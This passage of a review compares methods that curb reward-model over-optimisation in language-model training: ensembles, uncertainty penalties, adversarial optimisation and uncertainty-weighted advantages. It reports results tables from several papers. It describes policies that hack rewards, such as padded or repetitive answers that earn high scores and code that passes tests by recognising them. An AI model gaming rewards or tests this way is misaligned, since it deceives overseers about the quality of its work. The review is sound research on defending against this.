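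For best-of-n, they raised n to 12,500, a divergence of about 8.4 by the usual formula. Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. With correct labels, all three ensemble rules ended with gold scores up to about 30% above the average for single models, and none of them over-optimised. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the gold score under the mean peaked and then began to fall, while the scores under WCO and UWO did not decline.

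In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), which considerably lowered its final gold score. With noisy labels, the final result was best at β = 0.1 for the mean and at β = 0.01 for WCO and UWO. The ensemble methods remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

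Disagreement between the five models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20% with UWO, even at a low penalty weight of λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy to answers on which the models roughly agreed.

### How much the penalty adds to the average

The table shows how often the gold model preferred each ensemble's final answers to those of the single reward models, after training on noisy labels. A figure of 50% means no improvement.

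| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain. The penalty adds 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, even though the gold score had begun to fall when the mean of the 44-million-parameter models was optimised. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points, and averaging the smallest models was hardly better than using one of them. The two methods probably differ because best-of-n can only choose among answers the original policy wrote, while reinforcement learning can make previously rare answers common.

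These differences are somewhat uncertain. In reinforcement learning, the win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which of the five single models was the opponent. Coste and colleagues repeated their main training runs with three random seeds, but used only one seed for most of the others.

Eisenstein and colleagues found little benefit from pessimism. They tested best-of-n only up to n = 64, a divergence of about 3.2, and used existing preference data without added noise. The two sets of results are consistent if penalties help mainly when labels are noisy and optimisation is strong. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and judges.

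Some of Coste and colleagues' practical findings favour ensembles. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three improved performance noticeably, adding a fifth changed little, and most reasonable values of λ worked well. Picking one good reward model instead would not have been easy, because best-of-n did not over-optimise the model that was worst at predicting held-out comparisons but did over-optimise others that were better at it.

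### A Bayesian penalty on top of an average

Yang and colleagues also compared averaging against a penalty, using the same 7-billion-parameter gold model and a policy of the same size. They took the variance from the Laplace approximation described earlier instead of from disagreement.

One example from the paper shows how badly a policy can do without such protection. The prompt was a request for a company that gives back to the community. After long reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the policy produced a paragraph that ended by repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored it 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

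In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score eventually fell with a single reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it considerably. Averaging several models without a penalty also did much better than using one. Combining averaging with the penalty did better still, which suggests that the penalty corrected some errors that averaging had left. The paper shows these results as curves without win rates, so the benefit is hard to compare with the few points that UWO added. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to reinforcement learning, but it compares penalties only in best-of-n.

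The combined rule scores an answer by

mean of r_i − (k/n) · √(sum of Λ_i)

where r_i is the score from model i, Λ_i is that model's own estimate of its variance, n is here the number of models and k sets the strength of the penalty. If five models each report a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.45k. This is right if their errors are independent. If all five make the same error, the standard deviation of their mean is still 1, and the penalty should be k. The formula also leaves out any disagreement between the five scores, so it could give a small penalty to an answer that divides the models sharply.

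### Adversarial optimisation and a test with people

Zhang and colleagues tested their adversarial method, AdvPO, on larger models and included some human judgement. AdvPO searches a confidence set for the reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, and measures the policy's reward relative to reference answers.

An experiment on AdvPO used a gold model of 13 billion parameters, and a reward model and policy of 7 billion each. To encourage over-optimisation, it used preference data with 30% of the labels reversed and had no KL penalty. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell. Under AdvPO, it stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

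In this experiment, the uncertainty estimate for optimised answers rose during training as the gap between estimated and gold reward grew. Computing it requires only the embeddings from the reward model's last layer. On summaries of Reddit posts, disagreement between three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the gap. The rise in the uncertainty estimate is encouraging, but it was measured as an average over many answers and doesn't show that the estimate identified the overrated ones.

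Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences. They tested the results on 200 prompts from a dialogue dataset and 100 Reddit posts to summarise. GPT-4 compared the final answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. If its verdicts conflicted or it judged the answers tied, three people decided by majority vote. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

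| Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| The same with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Penalty on each answer, same uncertainty estimate | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Penalty on each answer, from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

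Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries came from the reference answers, which were high quality for that task. AdvPO led ordinary reinforcement learning by 57 points, but its lead fell to 16 points when the competing method also used reference answers. In that second comparison, which is the fairer test of pessimism, AdvPO won 71 dialogues and lost 50, and won 55 summaries and lost 39. If the methods were equally good, a combined difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 70 experiments.

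Part of this lead may come from the choice of when to stop training. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers kept the version of the policy with the highest estimated reward on held-out prompts, which could already be over-optimised. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Someone could apply that rule to ordinary reinforcement learning without changing the reward.

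The experiment shows that optimising for the worst case over the whole policy can work better than penalising each answer, as the theory predicted. It does not show that either is better than plain averaging, because none of the methods compared simply optimised an ensemble's mean.

### A reward model that predicts its own spread

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a single 8-billion-parameter model that returns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against it. To evaluate the results, they split their preference data in half and trained the reward models on one half and a separate judge on the other.

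With an ordinary reward model, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five models delayed the fall slightly. The new method delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached the highest score of any method tested. Over-optimisation still happened, so a developer would have to know when to stop. The ensemble supplied a mean and a standard deviation, but the paper does not report a run that optimised only the mean.

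The penalty in this method depends on more than the predicted standard deviation. Sun and colleagues measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier answers. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

They chose this measure because a standard deviation of 10 matters little if typical rewards differ by 10,000. But it could weaken the penalty on reward hacking. Suppose every earlier answer has a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with the same distribution has an overlap of 1. One with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.14, so it receives a much smaller penalty. An answer that the model greatly overrates would therefore count as fairly certain when it first appeared, and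 the penalty would grow only after such answers had become common.

In other tests in the paper, the measure was 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, the measure rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model learned the opposite preference and became confident in it. So the measure responds to unfamiliar material and inconsistent labels, but it would not detect raters who are consistently wrong.

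### Choosing familiar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) uses problems with known answers, so it doesn't need a gold model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and an open reward model chose among them. An answer counted as good only if it was correct.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The network predicts these features well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as the penalty. Researchers in reinforcement learning have used similar errors to reward curiosity about new situations, but here a larger error lowers the reward.

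The next table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512. The network's training included no problems from the two harder collections, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
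| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and still helped on the other collections, one of which isn't about mathematics. This is some of the best evidence that an uncertainty penalty can improve true outcomes under strong selection, because the judge had no learned preferences that the reward model could have in common with it.

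The last column, however, shows that choosing the most familiar answer, regardless of its estimated reward, worked nearly as well as the combined rule on GSM8K and better on the other two. Ignoring the reward model worked best when that model was poor. The experiment therefore supports staying near ordinary behaviour at least as much as it supports adjusting an estimated reward for uncertainty.

Formatting explains some of the gain. The instructions asked for the final number in a particular format, and the reward model often favoured long answers that left it out. In one case the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the combined rule ranked it 996th. The paper reports that the penalty filtered out many correct but badly formatted answers to easier problems, though a short program could do this too.

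The method's results depended little on the exact strength of the penalty, but they did depend on which features the network predicted. When it predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features in the same test. A larger network that predicted the features more accurately gave slightly worse results. The researchers think it also predicted the features of unusual answers too well.

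### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

Two papers from 2026 present methods for reducing the influence of uncertain rewards during training. Pan and colleagues designed theirs for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

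One overrated answer can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip and the policy writes four answers. A good, concise one scores 8, and one padded with repeated buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so training would discourage the good answer (advantage −0.15) and strongly encourage the padded one (advantage 1.66).

Pan and colleagues convert the width of each answer's conformal interval into a noise variance. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and call the remainder the signal variance. The new advantage is

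(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)) · (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the group mean still gives every answer equal weight, so the good answer stays below the mean. Its advantage worsens from −0.15 to about −0.22 because the formula divides by a smaller number. Weighting the mean by reliability would address this, at least when the padded answer is the one with the wide interval.

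The experiments don't measure reward hacking, although the abstract reports a reduction in it. They consist only of the tests on existing ratings described earlier, in which the method beat the best alternatives on HelpSteer by less than 2 percentage points. The paper leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained policies in small grid worlds and on simulated walking and hopping robots. The method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of networks disagrees about an action's long-run value, or when three simulated annotators disagree about the action's reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero when the annotations contained 10% to 30% noise.

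The argument for the method assumes that the average error in the reward is bounded by a function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. Under that assumption, a reward on which everyone agrees can't be very wrong, but shared errors call this into question. The result shows that discounting can work well where disagreement indicates errors. It gives little reason to expect discounting to work as well with human annotators who all like flattery.

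### The tests side by side

| Test | Optimisation | Judge | Compared with a plain average of rewards? | Main result | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Gold model | Yes | UWO added 0.4 to 3.6 points in best-of-n and 7 to 8 in reinforcement learning | Five reward models |
| Yang and colleagues | Best-of-n | Gold model | Yes | The penalty improved on the average | Variance calculation for each model |
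| Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Gold model, then GPT-4 and people | No | 126 wins and 89 losses against training with reference answers | One matrix and reference answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Model trained on the other half of the data | No | Decline began at about 3,000 steps instead of 1,500 | One extra output and comparisons with earlier answers |
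| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Best-of-n | Correct answers | No | 81.1% instead of 71.5% on GSM8K at n = 512 | Two extra network passes per answer |
| Pan and colleagues | None tested | Existing ratings | No | Better predictions where the model was most certain | Extra outputs and a calibration set |
| Singha | Reinforcement learning | Simulated environments | No | Up to 93.6% fewer incidents | Several value networks and repeated annotations |

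Averaging alone was enough when labels were clean or selection was moderate, as in the noise-free best-of-n test by Coste and colleagues and most of the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. Pessimism helped most clearly in reinforcement learning with noisy labels, and even there it worked best when combined with a KL penalty.

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one, both to train and to score answers. AdvPO instead stores one matrix, which has about 17 million entries for embeddings of 4,096 numbers and is small beside a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The computation needed for an ensemble could also go towards a larger single model. In tests by Coste and colleagues, ensembles still helped as the reward models grew, but the tests did not compare ensembles with single models that used the same total computation.

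Pessimism can also reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues warn that a confidence set that is too large leads to worse policies, while one that is too small may leave out the true reward. They couldn't calculate the right size in advance, so they tried four values and checked whether uncertainty stabilised and how high the estimated reward was on held-out prompts. This is reasonable, but it relies on the same reward model whose errors the confidence set is meant to account for.

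### Judges that share the mistakes

A gold model is correct by definition, so experiments that use one include no raters who favour flattery or length for bad reasons. The reward models' errors in these experiments come mainly from too little data, random noise and small networks, and models trained with different seeds are more likely to disagree when errors have these causes. Gold-model tests may therefore make disagreement look more useful than it would be with human feedback.

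The judge in the experiment by Sun and colleagues has a different weakness. It was trained on the same four datasets as the reward models under test. If people in those datasets prefer long answers, both halves of the data will reflect that preference. A policy that learned to pad its answers could then score higher with both the reward model and the judge, and this would count as a success. The usual judge in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues appeared to have this weakness too.

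A high-scoring answer may also have obvious faults. Coste and colleagues give example answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with reinforcement learning against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The UWO policy avoided this repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues describe the cautious methods' answers as strong. Those answers were better written, but a reward learned from general preferences did little to favour a correct distance.

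Only Zhang and colleagues used people to judge trained policies, and only for the comparisons that GPT-4 did not settle. Their 300 prompts came from two familiar datasets. The policies in all the language-model experiments had between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable current systems. A stronger policy might find reward-model errors that small policies miss, but a stronger reward model might make fewer errors, so it is hard to predict whether the problem would grow or shrink in larger systems.

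### Rewards from checkers and tests

These results concern rewards that a neural network has learned. Much current training instead uses a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Such a program returns the same result every time for a given answer, so there is no posterior to average over and no ensemble disagreement to measure. Its mistakes come from what its programmers left out, such as a case that the tests don't cover.

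The choice between an average and a minimum still arises when there are several tests. If a program passes nine tests out of ten, its average score is 0.9 and its minimum is 0. Programmers normally use the minimum, a form of worst-case optimisation, because one failure can make a program useless. But a program that passes all ten tests by recognising them scores 1 under either rule, and only a new test would expose it.

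A penalty on unfamiliar answers could in principle catch some of these exploits, since it doesn't depend on the checker, but it would also reject unusual answers that are right. On MATH-500, accuracy with the penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* never exceeded 13.6%, because the most familiar answer to a hard problem is often wrong. A reliable checker would find a correct answer among the 512 whenever there was one, so adding the penalty would mainly discard good solutions.

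Many tasks need both kinds of reward, for example when code must pass its tests and be easy to read. A developer could penalise uncertainty only in the learned readability score and leave the test results alone. None of these experiments tried such a mixture, so they don't show whether the policy would then exploit gaps in the tests instead.
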